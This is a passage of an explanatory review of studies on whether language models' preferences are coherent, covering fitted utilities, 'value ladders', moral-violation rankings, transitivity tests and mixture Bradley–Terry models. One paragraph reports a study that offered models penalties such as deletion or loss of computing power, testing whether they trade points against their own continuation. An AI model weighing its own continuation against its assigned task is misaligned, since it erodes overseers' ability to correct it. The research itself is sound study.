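The cycle probability can therefore fall from 21% to 1% without any change in the ranking, if the model goes from following it 70% of the time to 99%. At 50%, the answers are equivalent to coin flips and the cycle probability is 25%. Mazeika and colleagues report a higher figure, 33%, for their random responder. The difference may come from how they treat ties, which occur in about 18% of pairs when each pair gets 20 coin flips.

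Real models follow a ranking more closely on some pairs than on others, because options that are far apart are easier to distinguish than close ones. Thurstone's formula allows for this. In the next table, the means of the library, park and pool stay at 1, 0 and −1, and only the variance changes.

| Variance of each option | Average win rate of the higher-ranked option | Probability of a cycle in single answers |
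|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 4% |
| 0.125 | 98% | 0.05% |

Decisiveness rises and cycles become rare, even though the model has the same ranking in every row. Less noise would also make the fitted utilities more accurate, because noise affects both the answers used to estimate them and the answers used to test them. A drop in noise could therefore explain all three of the study's main trends, so their agreement is weaker evidence for growing coherence than three independent trends would be.

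Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suggested that this is because the models learned from overlapping data. Noise could also explain part of the similarity. Two models with identical rankings will seem to disagree if both sets of utilities contain a lot of random error, and they will seem to disagree less as that error decreases.

Pooling 20 replies per pair reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove it. If a small model picks the library over the park 52% of the time, the majority of 20 replies will favour the library only about 57% of the time, counting a tie as half. With 2,000 replies, the figure would be about 96%. Asking small models the same questions many more times would show whether they have a faint ranking or none. If cycles persisted after thousands of replies with the options in both orders, noise could not explain them.

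Less noise helps users, who usually see a single reply. But it is only one kind of stability, and it does not show whether small models have less coherent underlying preferences.

### How detailed is the ranking?

The 92% accuracy for GPT-4o could reflect either a detailed ranking of 500 outcomes or a much cruder one, because the test pairs are random and many compare something plainly good with something plainly bad.

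A hypothetical model sorts outcomes into six tiers of equal size. It always picks the outcome from the higher tier, and chooses at random when both come from the same tier. Two random outcomes fall into different tiers five times out of six. The ranking predicts all of those choices and half of the rest by chance, for a total of about 92%. Choices among three outcomes can form a cycle only when all three come from the same tier. This happens in about one in 36 draws, and a quarter of those draws produce a cycle.

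| Number of tiers | Accuracy on random pairs | Probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 6 | 92% | 0.7% |

A model with six tiers would therefore match GPT-4o's accuracy and have a cycle probability below 1%, despite having no preferences among the 80 or so outcomes in each tier. GPT-4o probably makes finer distinctions than this, since it distinguished between $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 when the alternative was a car. But a model could achieve the same headline figures without them. The figures are also consistent with a modest explanation of the trend, in which weaker models separate good outcomes from bad ones and stronger models add finer distinctions. Accuracy on pairs of outcomes ranked close together would be more informative.

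Even when one ranking fits a model's choices well, several rankings might also fit them better. Chawla and colleagues tested this directly, using different data.

### Does the method simply work better on larger models?

Small models may also have preferences that forced choices measure poorly. Training teaches a chatbot to play an assistant with a certain character. A small model might represent that character's preferences reasonably well but fail to apply them when it has to compare two sentences and reply with a letter. The trend would then reflect how well the method works at different model sizes rather than a difference in preferences.

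The study's evidence against this comes from the models' activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted to predict a chosen quantity. Mazeika and colleagues gave models one outcome at a time and trained probes to predict its mean utility and variance from the activations. They then tested how well the probes' utilities accounted for the models' choices. In three Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of the best layer increased with size. It was near chance for small models and approached the accuracy of the directly fitted utilities for large ones.

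Probes don't rely on a model's written answers, so they might be expected to find any clear preferences that small models have but fail to express. The probes' failure in small models therefore counts against the objection.

The probe results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers trained each probe on the model's own forced choices. If a small model's answers are mostly noise, the probe has nothing reliable to learn from, and it will fail even if the activations contain a clear set of preferences. A fairer test would train a probe on the small model's activations to predict a large model's utilities, which are much less noisy. Success would show that the small model represents this information, but not that it uses that information to choose.

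Larger models also give probes more activations and more layers from which to pick the best result, and they represent almost everything better than small models do. Utility probes would show that preferences in particular emerge with scale only if their accuracy rose faster than that of probes for unrelated properties, such as whether a sentence mentions an animal. There may be no reason to expect preferences to develop faster than other knowledge, but then the probe results are part of a general improvement in how models represent text.

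The question's wording may also favor more capable models. The model must say which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, without being told what happens to the other option. It could treat the options as alternatives, so that choosing $10 means giving up a fall in poverty, or as two pieces of news, and pick the more welcome surprise. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that each model can assume its own starting point. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little value to news of a cure. If small models switch between readings more often, their answers will look less coherent even if they have the same preferences as large models.

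### The trend in newer models

The gap between small and large models may have narrowed since this study. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes, about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of choices on new pairs. Qwen3.5-9B, with only 9 billion parameters, reached 93.6%, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 93.4%. The best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, reached 95.6%.

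Qwen3.5-9B is far more capable than models of its size were in 2024, and its result fits the view that coherence depends more on capability than on parameter count. But a result from one small model isn't enough to conclude that size no longer matters. The scores also aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 92%, because these outcomes differ from the original 500.

Average accuracy varied more across topics than across models. It ranged from 92.1% for policies to 98.6% for religions, while the seven models' averages were within 2.2 percentage points of one another. The models' scores are now too close together for the test to show much about whether consistency is still rising with capability or has begun to fall.

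## Does a model still prefer an option after it is improved?

A model usually still prefers an option after it is improved, but not reliably. If a model prefers the library to the park, it should still prefer the library when the library extends its opening hours. In June 2026, Ajayi and colleagues tested this principle on ten models and found that, on average, the models' choices followed it at every step in only 59.5% of tests. Scores didn't rise steadily with model size. But a model that ignores improvements can get a perfect score, so the test is a poor way to judge which models are more coherent.

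Mazeika and colleagues had fitted a utility function to a fixed set of outcomes. The researchers wanted a harder test, because such a function can describe a model's choices without predicting how the model would respond if one of the outcomes changed. Improving an option is a simple change with a predictable effect, because a model that preferred the option before should still prefer it. For example, a model has a preference cycle if it prefers an improved library to the original, the original to a park, and the park to the improved library.

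### Seven steps from worse to better

Ajayi and colleagues started from Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and built a "value ladder" around each one they could use. The original outcome is the middle step, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Ajayi and colleagues give this example, in which every feeling lasts ten minutes:

| Step | What a human feels |
|---|---|
| 7 | Happiness more intense than ever before |
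| 6 | Happiness equal to the best moments of their life |
| 5 | Notably strong happiness |
| 4 | Happiness (the original outcome) |
| 3 | Mild, low-key happiness |
| 2 | Slight pleasantness |
| 1 | A faint flicker of contentment |

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new steps, and human reviewers chose 35 ladders for revision. The researchers excluded outcomes with no clearly better direction, such as growth in the number of Hindus, and outcomes that vary only in amount, such as receiving $10, which left 146 ladders.

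They then used another model, GPT-5.5, to audit the ladders in three ways:

- **Pairs:** GPT-5.5 chose between every two steps of a ladder, in both orders. The 123 ladders on which it picked the better step at least 95% of the time passed.
- **Side effects:** GPT-5.5 judged ten times whether each move up the ladder improved only the intended property or also changed something else. The researchers dropped 22 ladders with strong evidence of side effects and kept 124.
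- **Ranking:** GPT-5.5 put the seven shuffled steps in order. The 109 ladders that it ordered perfectly passed.

One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The check for side effects was lenient because it kept ladders with inconclusive results. GPT-5.5 found only nine of the 146 ladders clearly free of side effects at every step, and another 115 were inconclusive. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore have a step that GPT-5.5 did not clearly approve.

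For the main test, the researchers compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements from the original set. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, or about 420,000 questions per model. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves.

### What counts as a pass

The main score is strict monotonicity, the share of curves in which the win rate never falls from one step to the next. A curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes. If the fifth were 45%, the curve would fail, because the fifth step is better than the fourth but wins less often. Despite the word "strict", a curve still passes if consecutive steps have equal win rates.

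A curve that otherwise rises can fail because of one small dip, so Ajayi and colleagues added two less strict measures. An isotonic fit finds the closest curve that moves in only one direction and scores how well it matches the data, with 1 as a perfect match. The failing curve above scores 0.997. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test uses the individual trials to check whether better steps win more often than chance would explain. The average isotonic score was 0.93, and 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend.

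The step number also helped a fitted formula predict choices that the researchers had held back. Given one trial that the ladder item won and one that it lost, the formula rated a win as more likely in the first 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% after the researchers shuffled the step numbers. Models therefore do respond to improvements, but often not at every step.

Models usually recognised the better step, so misjudging it doesn't explain most of the failures. When they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Even if every error involved neighbouring steps, they would have ordered about 90% of neighbouring pairs correctly.

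Ajayi and colleagues describe one failure in which GLM-4.5-Hybrid, an open model, compared the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death. The ladder's win rate fell between steps 3 and 4, and again between steps 6 and 7. Wording could explain the fall at step 4, because the original outcome is a short, plain sentence, while Opus's versions describe the feeling at length. All the ladders combine an original outcome with steps that Opus wrote, so the researchers could check whether dips are especially common around the middle.

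A curve can also fail without containing a preference cycle. If the win rate against the alligator falls from 90% to 80%, the model still prefers both versions of happiness to saving the alligator. A cycle requires the win rate to fall from above 50% to below it. Ajayi and colleagues define a measure of clear switches across 50% but don't report its results, so the 40.5% of curves that failed could include many without a cycle.

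### Model size and reasoning

Six of the ten models took the test both with and without reasoning mode.

| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on | Significant trends, reasoning off | Significant trends, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
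| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Mini beat the standard GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning beat the standard model without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply increase with size and that reasoning seems to matter more. But OpenAI doesn't disclose the sizes of these models, and it may have distilled the smaller ones from the larger one.

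The open models without reasoning show the opposite pattern, with larger models scoring higher. Ministral-3B scored 58.2%, Llama-3.1-8B 60.0%, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 71.9% and the even larger GLM-4.5-Hybrid 79.5%. Four models from different companies can't establish a trend, but this evidence that size helps is as strong as the contrary evidence from the three GPT models.

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models and lowered it in GLM-4.5-Hybrid. The gains were largest in the GPT models, whose replies the researchers limited to 150 or 200 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the other reasoning models. They discarded replies without a readable answer, so if longer deliberations reached the limit, the remaining trials might have been the easier ones. The researchers also changed the prompt in reasoning mode, telling models to take their time.

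Reasoning also reduced the share of significant trends in all six models. Some of the higher scores may therefore come from flatter curves.

### Flat curves get full marks

A model that ignores every improvement would still score 100% for strict monotonicity if its win rate were the same at all seven steps, because the rate would never fall. This would happen if the model always picked the ladder item (a win rate of 100%), never picked it (0%), or always answered "A" (a pooled win rate of 50%).

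Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict monotonicity (80.1%) but the lowest share of significant trends (58.0%), so at least 22% of its curves passed the strict monotonicity test without showing a significant trend. Its average win rate stayed nearly flat from the bottom of the ladder to the top, although it ordered the steps correctly 98.2% of the time when comparing them directly.

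A flat curve can be coherent. Someone who thinks an alligator's life matters more than any ten minutes of happiness should save the alligator at every step. But the same curve could come from a model that ignores how happy the person is, so it provides little evidence about whether the model's preferences are coherent.

A better score would count only curves that never fall and also have a significant upward trend. The published figures set limits on this score. Opus with reasoning would lose first place, because it would score at most 58.0% and Nemotron without reasoning would score at least 61.5%. So many of Nemotron's curves met each condition that most must have met both. Reasoning would still raise Nano's score, from at most 25.3% to at least 35.0%. For Mini and the standard GPT-5.4, the limits are too wide to tell whether reasoning helps.

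In an earlier study, *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) treated flat curves as failures. They told eight models to maximise their points in a game where the highest-scoring move usually carried a penalty, such as deletion or a loss of computing power. In another version, a lower-scoring move earned the model free time. They varied the intensity of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and sampled 50 answers at each level. Five of the 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward met their standard for coherence, and 26 showed no trade-off.

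Claude Opus 4.1 made the same choice however much computing power it stood to lose. This response would pass a test of strict monotonicity, but Mikaelson and colleagues class it as no trade-off. A model that cared only about points, as the prompt asked, would also make the same choice every time. Newer models didn't consistently do better on this test. Gemini 2.5 Pro made at least weak trade-offs in all six categories, while Gemini 1.5 Pro made none. But GPT-5 made them in three categories, while the older GPT-4o made them in all six.

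### Small dips

Sampling noise can make a coherent model fail this test. Suppose a model's true win rates are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% as an option improves, and a researcher estimates each one from 20 independent trials. More than half the time, chance alone would make at least one estimate lower than the one before it.

The trials in this study weren't independent, because Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0. Without reasoning, this setting removes most of the sampling noise, but it can magnify small changes in probability near 50%. If the wording of a better step lowers its probability from 51% to 49% in one option order, all ten answers in that order flip and the pooled win rate drops by 50 percentage points. With reasoning, chance has more effect, since a tiny rounding difference early in a long answer can change its conclusion. The researchers define a check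 for noise that resamples each curve 2,000 times, but they don't report its results.

The scoring method may also explain the lowest score in the study. GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, scored 10.1%, compared with 79.5% for GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Ajayi and colleagues take this as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many possible characters, from which later training selects one. But they scored the base model by its probabilities instead of its replies. Probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so a curve could fail because of a tiny dip, while replies at temperature 0 produce many ties. On both of the more lenient measures, the base model did slightly better than the assistant.

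Improving an option in numerical steps might work better than changing its description, because numbers leave less room for interpretation. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated returns and risks. The models nearly always rejected an investment that was worse on both counts, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. As one investment gradually improved, the models switched to it from a fixed alternative. This test only checks for a switch at some point, so a model could pass even if its preference for the investment sometimes weakened as the investment improved. Adding an irrelevant third investment, worse than both others, could also change how strongly the models preferred one of the original two.

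### Differences between topics

Strict monotonicity varied widely by topic. Without reasoning, it averaged 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. With reasoning, the averages were 39%, 43% and 89%. GPT-5.4's rate rose with reasoning from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which are deeper on religion than on saving species. They argue that noise can't be the explanation because it would affect every topic equally, but noise changes choices most when two options are close in value. If saving a species beats nearly every comparison statement, its curves will stay near 100% and pass, however noisy the model is elsewhere. Some topics also have very few ladders, with four for life and species, three for personal freedom and one for religion.

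Another possible explanation is that models are more coherent on topics closer to their training as assistants. Lazar proposes this hypothesis in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, but he and his colleagues have not yet tested it. He suggests that on other topics a model may fall back on the mixture of characters in its base model. He also cautions that the ladder test isn't meant to predict what models would choose in the real world.

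### Ranking moral violations at different levels of severity

Changing how serious something is can also test whether a model has a ranking at all. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted one-sentence descriptions of violations of seven moral principles (authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity) into six levels of severity, based on people's ratings. For physical care, the violation at the most severe level is a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and the one at the mildest level is a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler.

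Unlike a value ladder, this design changes all the options together, so a model could reasonably rank the principles differently at each level. The researchers tested only whether it ranked them consistently within a level. For every pair of violations, they asked the model which was worse, then repeated the question with the order reversed. Testing five models without reasoning, at six levels and in both orders, produced 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly, which eliminated sampling noise.

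| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | In every pair, the violation ranked worse has a probability of at least 50% | 36 of 60 |
| Decisive single ranking | The same, with a probability of at least 90% | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | The probabilities could come from drawing a ranking at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

A set of choices can fit a single ranking without fitting a mixture of rankings. If a model always picks x over y and y over z, every ranking in the mixture must put x above z, so the model must also pick x over z every time. A single ranking can still fit if the model picks x over z only half the time.

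Passing 36 sets is far better than chance, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choices among seven options are transitive. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in ten of its 12 sets and a decisive ranking in six. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a single ranking in nine, but never a decisive one. The five models come from different companies and the study doesn't compare their sizes, so GPT-5.2's lead isn't evidence about scale.

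Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the transitivity violations in 26 of 30 cases. At the fourth severity level, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical care worst in one order and second from last in the other. Based on its two rankings, it chose the option in the same position, first or second, in both orders for 18 of the 21 pairs. Both sets of answers were transitive, so a model can pass a transitivity test even when the order of the options largely determines its choices.

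Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues pooled all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. The pooled rankings for DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini match none of their individual sets. GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is identical to its ranking at the fourth severity level in both orders, although the researchers state that no pooled ranking matched an individual set. Human raters also judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations at every level, so even a stable ranking might reflect the severity of the examples instead of the importance of the principles.

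The value ladders also pool the two orders. A model's pooled curve could therefore rise smoothly even if the curve for each order dips, as long as each fall in one order coincides with a larger rise in the other. Scoring the two orders separately would show how often this happens.

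## Are contradictory choices random noise or several rankings mixed together?

Neither random noise nor a mixture of rankings explains all the evidence. Chawla and colleagues found that seven language models contradicted themselves more than the standard statistical models of a noisy ranking allow, and that a mixture of several rankings often predicted their choices better. But a single ranking with less regular noise could produce many of the same contradictions, and other studies have found choices that no mixture of rankings can explain.

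### The rule a noisy ranking should follow

Suppose a model picks the library over the park in 70% of trials and the park over the pool in 80%. If these choices come from one ranking plus random noise, the library should beat the pool in at least 80% of trials. Under this rule, called strong stochastic transitivity, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. If the library beats the pool only 60% of the time, the deficit is 20 percentage points.

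The rule holds in the standard random utility models because their noise has the same distribution for every option. A win rate therefore depends only on the gap between two scores, and it rises as the gap grows. The gap between the library and the pool is the sum of the other two gaps, so it can't be smaller than either. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a win rate of 90% in this example.

A deficit can occur without a cycle. At 60%, the library still beats the pool, so one ranking still describes which option wins each pair. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits preferences into a part that follows a ranking and a cyclic part, and shows that the cyclic part breaks the strong rule well before it creates a cycle. Suppose a ranking alone would give win rates of 60% for the library over the park, 60% for the park over the pool and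 70% for the library over the pool. A cyclic part adds the same number of points to each of the first two rates and subtracts it from the third. The choices break the rule once that number exceeds 5, but they form a cycle only once it exceeds 20.

### Testing the rule on seven models

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items. Two sets called for judgment. In one, the models chose the funnier of two jokes, and in the other, they chose which of two people a runaway car should hit in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. The other two sets had right answers, and the models chose which of two cities has more people or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in each set, using four wordings and both orders, and labeled the options with random letters. Two of the joke prompts also told the model that it was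 a comedian.

Chance alone produces some deficits, so the researchers needed to know how large a deficit to expect. They built a null distribution, which is the range of results that noise around one ranking would produce:

1. They gave each item a Borda count, its average win rate against the other 49.
2. They fitted a curve that converts the difference between two Borda counts into a win rate. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell and gave 50% for two equal items.
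3. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of choices, with the same number of trials per pair as in the real data, and calculated the average deficit in each.

The real deficits were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. The researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, so that neither could explain the excess. The table gives the median excess across the eight, in percentage points.

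| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | not reported | 1.7 | 0.02 |

Larger models tended to have a smaller excess, but the largest, Qwen 3.6 35B, had one of the highest on Moral Machine. This is weak evidence that structural incoherence falls with size, because there are only seven models and the two largest are also among the newest.

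The null distribution is approximate because it uses Borda counts in place of the underlying scores. This substitution works best when the scores are close together, which is a questionable assumption for city populations, where some gaps are enormous.

### One ranking can still break the rule

Chawla and colleagues' test rules out a single ranking only if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. They conclude more broadly that no single ranking can explain the deficits, and they state that all random utility models obey strong stochastic transitivity. Makhijani and Ugander point out in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) that such guarantees require both conditions on the noise.

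Mazeika and colleagues fitted a version of Thurstone's model to their 500 outcomes that doesn't meet the second condition, because it gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose the library, park and pool have means of 1, 0 and −1. The park and pool each have a variance of 0.5, while the library has a variance of 8.5, perhaps because the language model's responses about libraries vary a lot. The library beats the park 63% of the time, the park beats the pool 84%, and the library beats the pool 75%. The deficit is 9 points even though there is only one ranking.

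Noise that affects two options together can have the same effect. Suppose the town is choosing among a library, a reading room and a pool, and how strongly the model favors books varies from reply to reply. This variation raises or lowers the library and the reading room together, so it hardly affects the choice between them, but it makes both comparisons with the pool noisy. The library might beat the reading room 90% of the time, the reading room beat the pool 60% of the time, and the library beat the pool 64% of the time. That is a deficit of 26 points, again from a single ranking. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews models that allow for this dependence and notes that it changes which transitivity rules hold. Chawla and colleagues list correlated noise as a limitation because their method can't separate it from a mixture of rankings.

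A cycle in the true win rates is stronger evidence against a single ranking than a deficit is. If the noise follows a bell curve, the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the variances, so a single ranking can't produce a cycle. This makes GPT-OSS 20B's cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman harder to attribute to noise. But the main results measure the size of the deficits, not how many of them amount to cycles.

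Even independent noise can create a cycle if its shape differs enough between options. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of four dice:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

With Efron's four dice, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Nothing suggests that a language model's noise behaves like these dice, but a cycle alone doesn't prove that a model is mixing several rankings, because random rolls can produce one too.

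### How consistent rankings combine into a cycle

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's contradictions come from mixing rankings that are each consistent. The idea comes from the theory of voting. Ramon Llull noticed in the thirteenth century that consistent voters can produce an inconsistent result, and the Marquis de Condorcet formalised the paradox in the eighteenth. Suppose three voters rank the town's projects:

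| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Library | Park | Pool |
| 2 | Park | Pool | Library |
| 3 | Pool | Library | Park |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer the library to the park, voters 1 and 2 prefer the park to the pool, and voters 2 and 3 prefer the pool to the library. Each option beats the next by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, although no individual voter's preferences do.

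A language model could behave the same way if each reply followed one of the three rankings at random. It would pick the library over the park, the park over the pool and the pool over the library, each in 67% of trials. Chawla and colleagues call such a mixture a "parliament of thoughts". They think it is plausible because models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators.

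A mixture of rankings can't explain every cycle. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three win rates from a mixture can add up to at most 200%. Condorcet's voters reach that limit. If a model chose the library over the park, the park over the pool and the pool over the library, each in 90% of trials, the total would be 270%, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

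### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

To look for several rankings, Chawla and colleagues extended Bradley and Terry's model. Each ranking in the mixture, which they call a component, has its own scores. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Σₖ πₖ × [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−dₖ)) ]

where πₖ is the share of replies that follow component k, dₖ is x's score minus y's in that component, and αₖ is the share of its replies that are coin flips. The researchers added the coin flips because models often refuse to choose in hard dilemmas, or state that they are picking at random.

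Suppose 60% of replies come from a component whose scores imply a 90% chance of choosing the library over the park, and 40% come from one whose scores imply a 20% chance. If one reply in ten is instead a coin flip, these chances become 86% and 23%, and the library's overall win rate is 61%. A single component could also produce that win rate, so the mixture only helps if it fits the win rates of many pairs at once when a single set of scores can't.

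The model allowed up to five components, with a prior that favoured fewer. The researchers summarised the result as an effective number of components, e^(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), where πₖ is the share of component k. Two components with equal shares count as 2, while shares of 90% and 10% count as 1.4. This number depends only on the shares, so two nearly identical rankings count as much as two opposite ones.

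Adding components to a mixture never worsens its best fit to existing data, so the researchers tested the model on pairs it had not seen. They divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the model to four and predicted the win rates in the fifth, repeating this for each group. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest for half-lives and Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

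This test shows that one Bradley–Terry ranking is too simple, but a mixture may not be the right replacement. The comparison included no model with unequal or correlated noise, and a single ranking with such noise might have predicted the unseen pairs as well as the mixture did.

### How many rankings did each model have?

The table gives the effective number of components. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge reliably.

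| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

On Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking that spared children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. The human answers from the original experiment split into three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma 4's, while another, with 26%, spared doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Gemma 3 12B had about two rankings, and neither matched either of these human ones.

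Chawla and colleagues suggest that the newer and larger Gemma succeeded at alignment where the older one did not, in line with earlier findings that alignment improves with size. But the two Gemmas differ in generation and training as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of scale. Qwen 3.6 35B is larger than Gemma 4 but had almost three components, while OLMo 3 7B, the smallest model, had fewer components than DeepSeek-R1 14B. The comparison between the Gemmas also reverses on jokes, where Gemma 3 had one component and Gemma 4 had three. A proper test of scale would compare models of several sizes from one family, all trained the same way.

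The highest component counts are also the least certain. The researchers tested their method on artificial data with a known number of components. It recovered the components well in simple cases, but less well when there were five, when there were many similar rankings, or when most of the choices were coin flips.

### What is a component?

The factual questions show that a component can reflect persistent mistakes about particular items rather than a set of values. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". Denver is the 19th largest city in the country, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's dominant component ranked it 41st of the 50 cities. Two other components, which together made up 41% of the mixture, ranked it third, close to New York.

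Confusion about the prompt could also produce components in moral dilemmas. In the Moral Machine prompt, the model must choose whom to sacrifice, so a model that sometimes mistakenly chose whom to save would appear to have two opposite moral outlooks. The researchers suggest checking the components against the models' written reasoning or internal activations, which would help detect such errors.

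Some of the mixture's components could come from the prompts. The tests for deficits kept wording and order fixed, but the mixture model pooled the answers and had no term for wording or order. If telling a model to be a comedian changes which jokes it prefers, the pooled data will look like two rankings even if the model has one ranking under each prompt. Changing the task might also change which ranking a reply follows.

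The number of components is also only weakly related to how badly a model broke the rule. In this mixture model, a single component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so language models with one component should have had almost no excess deficit. Yet the excess averaged 3.3 points in the eight cases where the fit found one component, compared with 4.1 points in the other 19 cases with published figures. Gemma 4's single ranking on Moral Machine is one of the eight. Something other than a mixture must account for Gemma 4's deficits there, and unequal or correlated noise is a good candidate.

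### Choices that no mixture can explain

Only 13 of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets of moral choices passed the mixture test. The test doesn't assume Bradley and Terry's formula, so it covers mixtures of any kind. Failing it also rules out a single ranking with unequal or correlated noise, because each draw of the noise puts the options in some order, and the draws together form a mixture. Therefore, neither a noisy single ranking nor a mixture of rankings explains the other 47 sets.

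The test is strict for confident models. A model that picks A over B and B over C with 99% probability must pick A over C at least 98% of the time to pass, so a small departure can make it fail. Reasoning mode, which the study didn't use, might also change the result.

After averaging, a mixture fitted the choices again. The four models whose pooled choices fitted a single ranking also fitted a mixture, including Gemini, which had not fitted one in any individual set. Averaging conflicting answers pulls win rates towards 50%, and a mixture can always explain win rates of 50%. Chawla and colleagues' pooling of prompts could have had a similar effect.

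Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, found the same problem when they varied the temperature. They gave 20 open models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, choices between gambles from five sets, each in six formats, for 30 tests per model. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2, the average number of tests consistent with a mixture of rankings increased from 25.2 to 28.1, because the models' choices had moved closer to coin flips and not because their preferences had become more coherent.

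Chat-trained models' choices fitted a single ranking more often than base models' choices did (24.4 tests out of 30, compared with 19.9), but they fitted a mixture of rankings less often (24.9 compared with 28.5). A researcher could therefore conclude that chat training makes preferences either more coherent or less coherent, depending on whether coherence means fitting a single ranking or a mixture.

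The gambles also point to a third explanation for cycles, in which a model applies one fixed rule to options with several attributes. Consider three gambles from the study:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 in 24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8 in 24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9 in 24 | $4.50 |

A single rule can produce contradictory choices without noise or a second ranking. A person might ignore a small difference in the odds and take the larger prize, but choose the better odds when the difference is large enough to notice. Suppose gamble A has the largest prize and the worst odds, C has the smallest prize and the best odds, and B is in between. That person can then pick A over B and B over C, but C over A. The psychologist Amos Tversky documented this pattern in people in 1969. Song and colleagues found 330 cycles in 6,000 trios of gambles, and 222 of them ran in this direction.

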